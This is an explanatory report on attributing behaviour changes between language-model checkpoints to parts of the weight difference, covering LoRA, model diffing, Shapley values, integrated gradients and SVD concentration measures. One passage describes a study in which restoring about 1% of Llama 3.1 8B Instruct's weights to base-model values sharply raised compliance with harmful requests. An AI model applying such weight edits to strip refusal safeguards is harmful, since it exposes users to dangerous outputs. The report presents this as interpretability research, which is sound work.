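# Attributing behaviour changes between model checkpoints to components of the weight difference

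## Model checkpoints, weight differences and the question asked of them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Training a model further produces a new set of weights and usually changes how the model behaves. For example, it may answer medical questions better or refuse fewer requests. Anyone who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. This report is about attempts to split that difference into parts and find out which part, if any, produced the change in behaviour. These attempts belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how the internal workings of neural networks relate to their behaviour.

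### Weights and activations

Weights stay fixed while a model runs. Activations do not: they are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a particular input, and they differ from prompt to prompt. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, the activations at each position in the text form a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

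$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

The attention part moves information between positions. Each of its heads has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one position draws on another, and the value and output matrices determine what passes between them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original size. Gated variants, such as the one in Llama 3, have a third matrix.

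### Where checkpoints come from

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually by combining three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with the responses the developers want. Preference training uses pairs of a better and a worse response, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well, for instance because a program verifies that they are correct.

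*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete training sequence. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners pre-trained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then added 50 or 100 billion more so that the models could handle longer texts. They trained the "Think" and "Instruct" models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and trained "RL-Zero" with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They released checkpoints at every stage, which *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training affects the way models read out what they represent, uses to follow a change from one stage to the next. The study does the same with Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage.

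Many developers publish less than this, perhaps only a base model and a finished one. The weight difference between those two combines all the changes made in between.

### The update, and when subtraction makes sense

The update, or weight difference, is the later checkpoint's weights minus the earlier checkpoint's weights:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{later}} - W_{\text{earlier}}.$$

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls the same quantity a task vector when the earlier checkpoint is a pre-trained model and the later one is its fine-tuned descendant. Updates from successive stages add up. If $W_0$ is a base model and $W_1$, $W_2$, $W_3$ are the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, then

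$$W_3 - W_0 = (W_1 - W_0) + (W_2 - W_1) + (W_3 - W_2).$$

Someone who has only $W_0$ and $W_3$ can compute the left-hand side but none of the terms on the right. The update is the difference between the final and starting weights, so it does not show the path training took between them.

Subtracting one model's weights from another's requires that the two models share an architecture, since otherwise their matrices differ in number or shape, and that the matrices correspond. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), which examines the updates that turned two general models into medical ones, requires corresponding tensors (arrays of weights) to match in shape and role, and treats architectural similarity alone as insufficient. It reports 319 matching weight matrices and no mismatches between Gemma-3-4B-IT and its medical descendant, MedGemma-4B-IT.

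The remaining condition, shared lineage, is less obvious. The hidden units of an MLP have no natural order. Swap two of them, by exchanging two rows of the matrix that feeds them and the matching columns of the matrix that reads from them, and the network computes exactly what it computed before. Yet the weights have moved. If the first matrix had rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the swap alone produces this "update":

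$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, can change every entry in its weight matrices without changing its behaviour. Two models trained from separate random starting points generally have their units in unrelated orders, so most of the difference between their weights comes from this reordering. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed algorithms that permute one network's units to match another's before the weights are combined. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, extends the approach to collections of networks, mapping them all into one shared parameter space.

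Fine-tuning mostly avoids the problem because the later checkpoint keeps the earlier one's units in the same order. However, a unit's function may still change. Barez and colleagues report that the directions representing particular concepts can rotate during fine-tuning, and that a capability can persist while the parts that implement it change.

### An example with four numbers

Suppose that one weight matrix looks like this at two checkpoints:

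$$W_{\text{earlier}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{later}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtraction leaves a single nonzero entry:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand side is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector. Any nonzero matrix of this form has rank one. It responds to one input direction, given by the row, and writes to one output direction, given by the column. For an input $(x_1, x_2)$, it adds $x_2$ times (0.5, 0) to the output.

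For the input (0, 1), the earlier matrix gives (0, 1) and the later one gives (0.5, 1). For the input (1, 0), both give (2, 0), because that input has no component along the direction $\Delta W$ responds to. Most inputs are a mixture of the two. For example, the earlier matrix gives (6, 1) for the input (3, 1), and the later one gives (6.5, 1).

If the layers below never produce an activation with a nonzero second coordinate, this update has no effect on the model's outputs. If they produce one only when the prompt contains a certain rare phrase, before-and-after tests that omit the phrase will not detect any change in behaviour.

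Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns, and an update to one of them is in general a sum of many rank-one matrices. One popular method of fine-tuning caps their number in advance. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

A LoRA adapter for a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns is a pair of thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The update to $W_0$ is the product $BA$, up to a constant factor, and is a sum of at most $r$ rank-one matrices. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter initially leaves the model unchanged. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues found that an $r$ of one or two could suffice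 where the full rank was 12,288. With $r = 4$ and adapters on only the query and value matrices, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, developers can add the update to $W_0$ and run the model as usual. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, restates this step.

Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, has no such cap. The cap makes LoRA updates convenient to study, but they can also be somewhat misleading. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and froze the MLPs, partly for simplicity. If someone located a new behaviour in the attention weights of one of their updates, the result would reflect that choice and wouldn't show where the model would have learned the behaviour without the restriction.

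### Model diffing

After an edit, programmers usually read the diff, the list of lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. According to the history in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, the Clarity Team at OpenAI proposed a similar approach for neural networks in 2018, in which reviewers would check a new model's safety by concentrating on how it differs from one already in use. The idea reached a wider public through *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), an account of the opinions of the team's leader. That account describes "model diffing" as a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, which overseers could also use to follow a single model through training.

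The analogy with code diffs is weakest on readability. A programmer can understand a line of code, and an ordinary edit leaves most lines unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight, and a single weight means very little. The blog post *A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable model diffs* reasonably counts adapters among the diffs of machine learning, but nobody can read one. Researchers have therefore also looked for the difference between checkpoints outside the weights.

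Some methods compare outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe in plain words how two models behave differently. This method did about as well as one based on internal features and typically found more abstract differences. *Diff Mining* (2026) computes the logits of the base and fine-tuned models on the same texts. Logits are the raw scores that a model assigns to each possible next token. The simpler version of the method ranks tokens by how often they appear among the largest changes in these scores.

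Others compare activations, often with a crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. A crosscoder learns one such list for two models at once, with a separate output vector per model for each feature. A feature counts as shared if its vectors are sizeable in both models, and as exclusive to one model if its vector for the other is close to zero. The first comparison of this kind, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, was between Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Of a million features in total, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and most of these were not immediately interpretable.

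Later work has made researchers more careful with such lists. A crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an existing one whose direction rotated, so Barez and colleagues advise treating features exclusive to one model as hypotheses. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, leave open whether differences in features reflect differences in how the models compute. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add that earlier crosscoders work less well when fine-tuning is narrow, so they change the training objective to favour directions that differ between the two models.

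Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, which weight subtraction cannot do. However, the weight difference contains everything that training changed, including changes that no tester's prompts bring out. It also shows where in the model those changes were made. A difference in activations at layer 20 may come from a changed matrix in layer 3, since that matrix alters the activations of every later layer, even those whose weights did not change. An experimenter can also add part of an update to the earlier model, or remove it from the later one, and run the result. Running the model is necessary in any case, because the weights alone do not show which inputs a matrix will receive.

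### Three claims that are easy to run together

When a model scores higher on medical exam questions after further training, the weakest claim one can make is that its behaviour changed. This can be shown by comparing the two checkpoints' outputs, without examining the model's internals. The comparison needs the same questions, prompt format and scoring rule for both checkpoints, and enough questions to tell a gain from noise. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* uses 1,810 multiple-choice questions as its medical measure and resamples them 2,000 times to obtain confidence intervals.

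The claim that the weight update causes the behaviour change needs its own evidence, because two releases of an assistant can also differ in the instructions that the operator places before every conversation, the settings for sampling text or the filters around the model, and any of these can alter what users see. A reconstruction test provides this evidence by adding the whole update to the earlier model, holding everything else fixed, and checking that the measured change appears. If the update covers every parameter, the sum is the later model by definition, as *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* notes of task vectors, so the test can only rule out causes outside the weights. The test is more informative when the update leaves out some parameters. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* adds only weight matrices from the part of the model that processes text, and leaves out the image encoder, the embeddings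 (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the normalisation parameters and the output head. The medical gain still appeared, so it made sense to search those matrices for the component behind it.

The claim that one component is responsible is the hardest to support. A component is one of a set of parts that add up to the update, such as all the MLP matrices together or a single rank-one matrix. A sufficiency test adds the component alone to the earlier model and measures how much of the change appears. A rollback test removes it from the later model and measures how much of the change disappears. The two tests can disagree, for example when either of two components would have been enough to produce the change. A component that makes up most of the update may also do well on both tests regardless of its role. Both tests therefore need a matched control, which is a randomly chosen part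 of the same update with the same size or energy (the sum of its squared entries). Even a component that does well on both tests and beats the control may be a small part of the mechanism. As Barez and colleagues point out, transformers can process the same information redundantly in many places, and knowing where a behaviour can be influenced does not explain how the model computes it.

The answer also depends on how one cuts the update up. Return to the four-number matrix and suppose that training had raised its lower-right entry too, from 1 to 1.2:

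$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the behaviour depends only on the first output coordinate. Splitting the update by entry gives two components, and the 0.5 passes the sufficiency and rollback tests while the 0.2 fails both. But the same matrix is also the column (0.5, 0.2) times the row (0, 1), so it can be treated as a single rank-one component, which gets all the credit even though it includes the irrelevant 0.2. Singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one matrices ordered by size, gives this single component. Learned parameter decomposition, which trains rank-one parts to fit the model's own computation, may give a different result. The entry-by-entry and rank-one splits add up to the same update, so the two checkpoints alone give no reason to prefer either.

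## When part of an update can be credited with a behaviour change

Suppose that someone has settled on a way of cutting the update into components $C_1, \dots, C_n$, so that

$$W_{\text{later}} = W_{\text{earlier}} + C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n.$$

Let $m(W)$ be a behaviour score, such as the percentage of medical questions that a model with weights $W$ answers correctly, and let $\Delta m = m(W_{\text{later}}) - m(W_{\text{earlier}})$ be the change to explain. A component's share is the fraction of $\Delta m$ that it gets credit for. The sufficiency test gives one definition and the rollback test another:

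$$s_i = \frac{m(W_{\text{earlier}} + C_i) - m(W_{\text{earlier}})}{\Delta m}, \qquad r_i = \frac{m(W_{\text{later}}) - m(W_{\text{later}} - C_i)}{\Delta m}.$$

If every component added a fixed number of points regardless of which others were present, $s_i$ and $r_i$ would be equal and the shares would sum to 1. In a neural network, a component's effect may depend on which others are present, so neither result is guaranteed.

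### Two components and ten points that belong to neither

In a hypothetical update with two components, A and B, the earlier model scores 50 and the later one scores 70. Adding A alone to the earlier model raises the score to 58, and adding B alone raises it to 52.

The sufficiency shares are 8/20 = 0.4 for A and 2/20 = 0.1 for B. Removing A from the later model leaves the earlier model plus B, which scores 52. That is a loss of 18 points, so A's rollback share is 18/20 = 0.9. Removing B leaves the earlier model plus A, which scores 58. That is a loss of 12 points, so B's rollback share is 12/20 = 0.6. The sufficiency shares sum to 0.5 and the rollback shares to 1.5.

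Both tests are working correctly. A adds 8 points by itself, B adds 2, and together they add 20, so 10 points appear only when both are present:

$$70 - 58 - 52 + 50 = 10.$$

This quantity is the interaction between A and B. The sufficiency test excludes it from both shares, and the rollback test includes it in both.

Interactions arise easily in a network with several layers. Suppose a signal passes through a weight $u$ in an early layer and a weight $v$ in a later one, so that the output is $uv$, and both weights start at 1. If training raises $u$ by $a$ and $v$ by $b$, the output rises by $a + b + ab$, and the $ab$ term is present only when both weights change. The two changes are in different matrices, so they are orthogonal as vectors in weight space, but they still interact.

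The scoring rule can also produce an interaction. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question trails the leading one by 1.5 logits, and A and B each narrow the gap by 1. Their effects on the logits are additive, but accuracy changes only when both are applied, because neither alone closes the gap. Interactions can also be negative. When either component alone would have been enough to produce the full change, both sufficiency shares are 1 and both rollback shares are 0.

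Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured interactions of this kind in Pythia-1B, an open model with 154 released training checkpoints, treating its 144 attention heads and MLPs as the components. When they displace the weights of two components together, the change in the model's predictions differs from the sum of the two separate changes. They call the difference the mixed terms. For displacements $u_a$ and $u_b$, the leading mixed term is $u_a^\top F_{ab} u_b$, where $F_{ab}$ is a block of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the predictions diverge as the weights move. On a bracket-matching task, this term tracked the interaction they saw when they removed both components' outputs. They displaced weights around a single checkpoint, so the result shows that interactions can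 be estimated from local geometry, but not how large they are in a real update.

### Shapley values

One way to make the shares sum to 1 is to add the components one after another and credit each with the points gained at its turn. The result then depends on the order. If A goes first, it gets 8 points and B gets 12. If B goes first, it gets 2 and A gets 18. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages over all orders:

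$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, m(W_{\text{earlier}} + P_i + C_i) - m(W_{\text{earlier}} + P_i) \,\big],$$

where $P_i$ is the sum of the components that come before $C_i$ in the order. Here that gives A 13 points and B 7.

| Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rollback | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| A first, then B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
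| B first, then A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Shapley | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |

Analysts in other fields use the same method to explain changes in a number. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies it to errors in loan-loss forecasts, because the results of swapping in component models' estimates one at a time depend on the order. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) is closer to the case of two checkpoints, since it attributes a change in an output to changes in both the inputs and the mechanism, replacing old with new one piece at a time. It also notes that shares can be negative, as they would be for a component that lowers the score while the rest of the update raises it.

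The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with all four properties listed in *Explaining the "Why"* (2026). The shares sum to the total change (completeness). A component that never makes a difference gets a share of zero (dummy). Two components that always contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry). If the score is the sum of two other scores, each component's share is the sum of its shares for those two scores (linearity).

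These are reasonable requirements for a rule that divides credit, but they are not facts about the network. With two components, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally between them. If A creates a new internal signal and B lets a later layer use it, the four measured scores don't justify crediting five of the ten points to A and five to B.

Computation is a further difficulty. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that a complete causal account of $n$ components requires an intervention on each of their $2^n$ subsets. Ten components need 1,024 models and thirty need over a billion, each with its own run of the benchmark. Sampling some of the orders takes less computation, but the hybrid checkpoints may still be unlike any trained model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised a similar worry about crediting a prediction to parts of the input.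 In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, they worried that partial mixtures can be very unlike anything the network met in training. The worry extends to hybrid checkpoints because no training run produced a model with, for example, only components 3, 8 and 11.

### Gradients and paths

The gradient $\nabla m$ lists how fast the score changes as each weight changes. For a small component,

$$m(W_{\text{earlier}} + C_i) - m(W_{\text{earlier}}) \approx \langle \nabla m(W_{\text{earlier}}), C_i \rangle,$$

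where the brackets mean: multiply matching entries and add up the products. Once someone has computed the gradient, each further component costs only this multiplication. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use gradient attributions in their decomposition method because testing every combination of components would cost too much.

Gradient-based attribution only works if the score varies smoothly with the weights. Accuracy does not, because a tiny change in the weights usually alters no answers, which makes the gradient zero. The log-probability of the correct answer is often used instead, but a component may not matter equally for both scores.

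Even with a smooth score, the gradient describes only how the score changes near one checkpoint. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose $x$ is a weight that training moves from 0 to 2, raising the score by 1. The gradient at the later checkpoint is 0, so the weight gets no credit. The gradient at the earlier checkpoint is 1, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives twice the true effect.

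Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to average the gradient along the straight line between the two endpoints. They proposed it for inputs, with a blank input as the starting point. For checkpoints, the starting point is the earlier model:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \big\langle \nabla m(W_{\text{earlier}} + t\,\Delta W),\; C_i \big\rangle \, dt.$$

In practice, one computes the gradient at multiple points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that attributing behaviour to inputs takes between 20 and 300 gradient calls.

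The shares add up to the whole change, and the proof is short. The components sum to $\Delta W$, so

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \int_0^1 \big\langle \nabla m(W_{\text{earlier}} + t\,\Delta W),\; \Delta W \big\rangle \, dt.$$

By the chain rule, the integrand is the rate at which $m$ changes as $t$ increases, so integrating it from start to finish gives the total change, $m(W_{\text{later}}) - m(W_{\text{earlier}})$. This still holds if $m$ has a few kinks, such as those that some common activation functions produce.

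The same argument works for any other smooth path between the two checkpoints, which is why adding up is such weak evidence that the shares are right. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are dials that add components A and B gradually, from 0 to 1, and that the score is

$$m = 50 + 8a + 2b + 10ab.$$

This reproduces all four scores in the example. Along the straight path, where $a = b = t$, A's share is the integral of $8 + 10t$, which is 13 points, and B's is 7. These are also the Shapley values. If the last term is replaced with $10a^2b$, the four scores stay the same, but A's share rises to about 14.7 points and B's falls to about 5.3. The Shapley values don't change, because they depend only on the four scores, while the integral also depends on the scores at intermediate dial settings. Turning dial A all the way up before B gives A 8 points and B 12 under either formula. In every case the shares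 add up to 20.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 3. On the straight path $x_1$ is always smaller, so it gets all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each variable half. They concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective", but argue for the straight path because it is the simplest and the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths may lose symmetry but keep the remaining properties. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) adds that a weighted average of several paths can also be symmetric, so symmetry does not single out integrated gradients. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*,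 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and then give sets of axioms that do single out the method. One set replaces symmetry with a stronger condition, symmetric monotonicity. Anyone who doubts that condition can reasonably reject the uniqueness result that depends on it.

If the components are whole matrices and the developers saved enough intermediate checkpoints, one could instead integrate along the path that training took. That path would suit a question about how the behaviour arose. There is no special reason to use the straight path for that question, since training probably never followed it.

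Arora and colleagues tested a straight-path attribution against one that learns directly from the result of the intervention. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model and let each row of the weight matrices take any value between the two:

$$\theta^* = \theta_b + \alpha \odot (\theta_s - \theta_b),$$

where $\theta_b$ and $\theta_s$ are the two sets of weights and $\alpha$ holds a number from 0 to 1 for each row. Their own method learns a ranking of the rows, using a reward for helpful answers to harmful requests. The comparison method, expected gradients, estimates the straight-path integral from randomly sampled points. With each ranking, they restored about 1% of the parameters to their base-model values. The score for complying with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 59.5 with expected gradients and to 84.0 with the learned ranking. On a test of following instructions, the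 model fell from 74.7 to 47.5 with the former and only to 71.7 with the latter.

So the straight-path method found weights that refusal depends on, along with much else. This is consistent with a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, cited by Arora and colleagues, which shows that an attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. For anyone planning to edit a model, the intervention is a better test than attribution.

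### The same update, cut differently

All of these rules take the components as given. Yet the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, is already a sum of two rank-one matrices in more than one way:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

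Any two perpendicular vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 give another such sum, $uu^\top + vv^\top$, so there are infinitely many. Suppose the update is the identity matrix and the score is the first coordinate of what it adds to the output for the input (1, 0). In the first split, one component gets a share of 1 and the other gets 0, while in the second, each gets 0.5. Because this score is linear, the components don't interact and every rule above agrees within each split, so the difference in shares comes entirely from the choice of split.

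A LoRA adapter seems to offer ready-made components, because its update $BA$ is a sum of columns of $B$ times rows of $A$. But for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM)(M^{-1}A),$$

and the re-mixed factors give exactly the same update. With two columns $b_1, b_2$ and two rows $a_1, a_2$, for instance,

$$b_1a_1 + b_2a_2 = b_1(a_1 - a_2) + (b_1 + b_2)a_2.$$

The model behaves identically under both factorisations, but the rank-one parts differ, and so, in general, do the shares of the behaviour change credited to them. A claim that "the second direction of the adapter" causes a behaviour therefore means little unless something other than the stored factors determines that direction. A rank-one adapter is the only exception, because re-mixing its two factors can only rescale them.

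Splitting the update by layer or component family avoids the ambiguity, but a mechanism may be spread over several layers or families. Braun and colleagues respond by requiring that the components sum to the weights, that as few as possible be needed for any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. Criteria like these can make one decomposition preferable to another, but they need their own justification.

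### Evidence for and against additivity

Most of these choices would matter less if interactions were usually small. The best-known evidence that interactions can be small comes from task arithmetic, the practice of adding and subtracting whole updates. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* fine-tuned CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, separately on eight image-classification tasks, then added the updates to the original model in different combinations. Models with two updates kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%.

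The researchers also reduced toxicity by subtracting an update. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting update from the original model, which cut the proportion of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so size alone doesn't explain the reduction, although a matched control drawn from the same update would be a stricter test.

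These results do not show plain additivity, because the researchers scaled the combined update by a factor chosen on held-out data. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also gives each update its own adjustable coefficient.

An early explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the model responds almost linearly, which would also make gradient attribution accurate. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this by replacing CLIP models with their first-order approximations around the pre-trained weights. With all eight updates added, the smallest model averaged 71.4% accuracy and its linear approximation 57.1%, compared with 48.4% before fine-tuning. By that measure, removing the nonlinear terms eliminated more than half of the gain.

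They propose a weaker condition, weight disentanglement. It holds if, for inputs from task $t$, the combined model behaves as though only that task's update were present:

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k \tau_k\Big) = f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pre-trained weights, $\tau_k$ is the update from task $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its scaling factor. The response to each update can be arbitrarily nonlinear. In the models tested, the condition held well for small scaling factors and failed for factors above 1. It also seems to result from pre-training. When randomly initialised networks were fine-tuned, the smallest reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the updates reduced accuracy to 5.5%, about the same as before training.

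*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) finds that the internal features of a model with two added updates are approximately the sum of the features of two models with one update each. It does not explain why summed features should make a good multi-task model.

None of this carries over easily to the components of a single update. Disentanglement concerns updates from separate training runs that act on separate inputs. The components of one medical update all act on the same medical questions and were trained together, so they could easily have come to depend on each other. Successfully adding a traffic-sign update to a satellite-image update is therefore weak evidence that the attention and MLP parts of either update are additive.

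Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, provide evidence from language models at a larger scale. They took the update that turned the Llama 3 base model into its instruction-tuned version and added it to the newer Llama 3.1 base model:

$$\Theta_{\text{Param}\Delta} = \Theta'_{\text{base}} + (\Theta_{\text{post}} - \Theta_{\text{base}}).$$

With 70 billion parameters, the resulting model reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 Instruct model's performance on average, without any training. It was much weaker in mathematics, scoring 49.8 against 66.2 on the MATH benchmark. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 was first trained on an invented biography of a "Dr. Fantasy", and then a post-training update was added. The combined model answered 76.7% of questions about him correctly and still followed instructions, while the official model answered none correctly. This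 is good evidence that a weight difference can transfer a behaviour change, even to a model it did not come from.

Cao and colleagues also claim that the scores are additive. They predict each transferred model's score by adding the old gain from post-training to the new base model's score, and report that the prediction explains over 99% of the variation, with a slope of 0.98. But this compares raw scores across many benchmarks, and models score higher on easy benchmarks than on hard ones whether or not the gains are additive. For the 70-billion-parameter models, some of the predictions are far off. On API-Bank, a test of tool use, the old base model scored 37.9, the new base model 13.3 and the old instruction-tuned model 85.2. Additivity predicts 60.6 for the transferred model, which actually scored 82.9. That is an interaction of 22 points, calculated as in the example with A and B. It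 is more accurate here to predict that the transferred model will match the old instruction-tuned model, since their scores were within 2.5 points of each other on all twelve benchmarks.

They also varied the scale of the added update from 0.5 to 1.5. Most scores formed a broad plateau that peaked near 1. The slope is close to zero at the peak, so gradient attributions computed there would sum to almost nothing, even though removing the update would undo nearly all of the gain.

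## What singular value decomposition shows about an update

A matrix can be split into rank-one parts in many ways, and singular value decomposition (SVD) selects one of them by a fixed rule. The input directions of the parts must be perpendicular to each other, so must the output directions, and the parts come in order of size:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

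Each $v_i$ is an input direction and each $u_i$ an output direction, both of length 1. The singular value $\sigma_i$, which is never negative, measures how strongly the update turns the first into the second. Take this update:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has singular values 3, 1 and 1. The first part responds to the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), the second to (0.71, −0.71, 0) and the third to (0, 0, 1). Because the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, each part's output lies along the direction it responds to. In general, the input and output directions differ.

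For an input $x$, the first part of the update contributes $u_1$ multiplied by $\sigma_1$ and by the dot product of $x$ with $v_1$. The other parts work the same way, and the sum of all the contributions is the update's output. For the input (1, 0, 0), the first part contributes (1.5, 1.5, 0), the second (0.5, −0.5, 0) and the third nothing. The total is (2, 1, 0), the same as ordinary matrix multiplication gives.

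Truncation keeps only the first few parts. Keeping one leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and no other rank-one matrix is closer to $\Delta W$ in terms of squared differences between entries. But the truncated update does nothing to the input (0, 0, 1), which the full update changes. A truncation can be the best approximation to the matrix and still miss everything the update does to a particular input.

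The rule does not always determine the directions uniquely either. The second and third singular values here are equal, so infinitely many pairs of directions satisfy the rule, as with the identity matrix. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate their directions by a large angle.

### Measures of concentration

An update's energy (the sum of its squared entries) is also the sum of its squared singular values, which is 11 in the example. The first part has 9 of the 11, an energy share of 82%. The stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the largest part:

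$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{9 + 1 + 1}{9} \approx 1.22.$$

The ordinary rank is 3, because it is the number of nonzero singular values, however small. This makes rank nearly useless for full fine-tuning, where even negligible changes can give a matrix full rank.

Researchers also report an "effective rank", which has several definitions. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, uses the reciprocal participation ratio. If $p_i$ is the energy share of part $i$, this is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, or 1.46 in the example. Another common definition divides the singular values by their sum, computes the entropy of the resulting proportions and takes its exponential, which gives 2.59. The definitions agree when all the singular values are equal and can differ enormously when one large value has a long tail of small ones behind it:

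| Singular values | Top energy share | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 82% | 1.22 | 1.46 | 2.59 |
| 10, then 300 ones | 25% | 4 | 15.5 | 288 |

An update with the last set of values could therefore have an effective rank of 15.5 in one paper and 288 in another.

### How concentrated real updates are

Kshirsagar measured the update from 150 steps of reinforcement learning on a chess-playing version of Qwen3-14B. Before it moves, this model does part of its reasoning in vectors that it feeds back to itself instead of writing out words. The training raised the proportion of legal moves from 48% to 61% on 100 test positions and reduced false claims of checkmate from 19 to zero. Both checkpoints consist of the same frozen model with a LoRA adapter of rank 16, so the update to each adapted matrix is a difference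 between two products,

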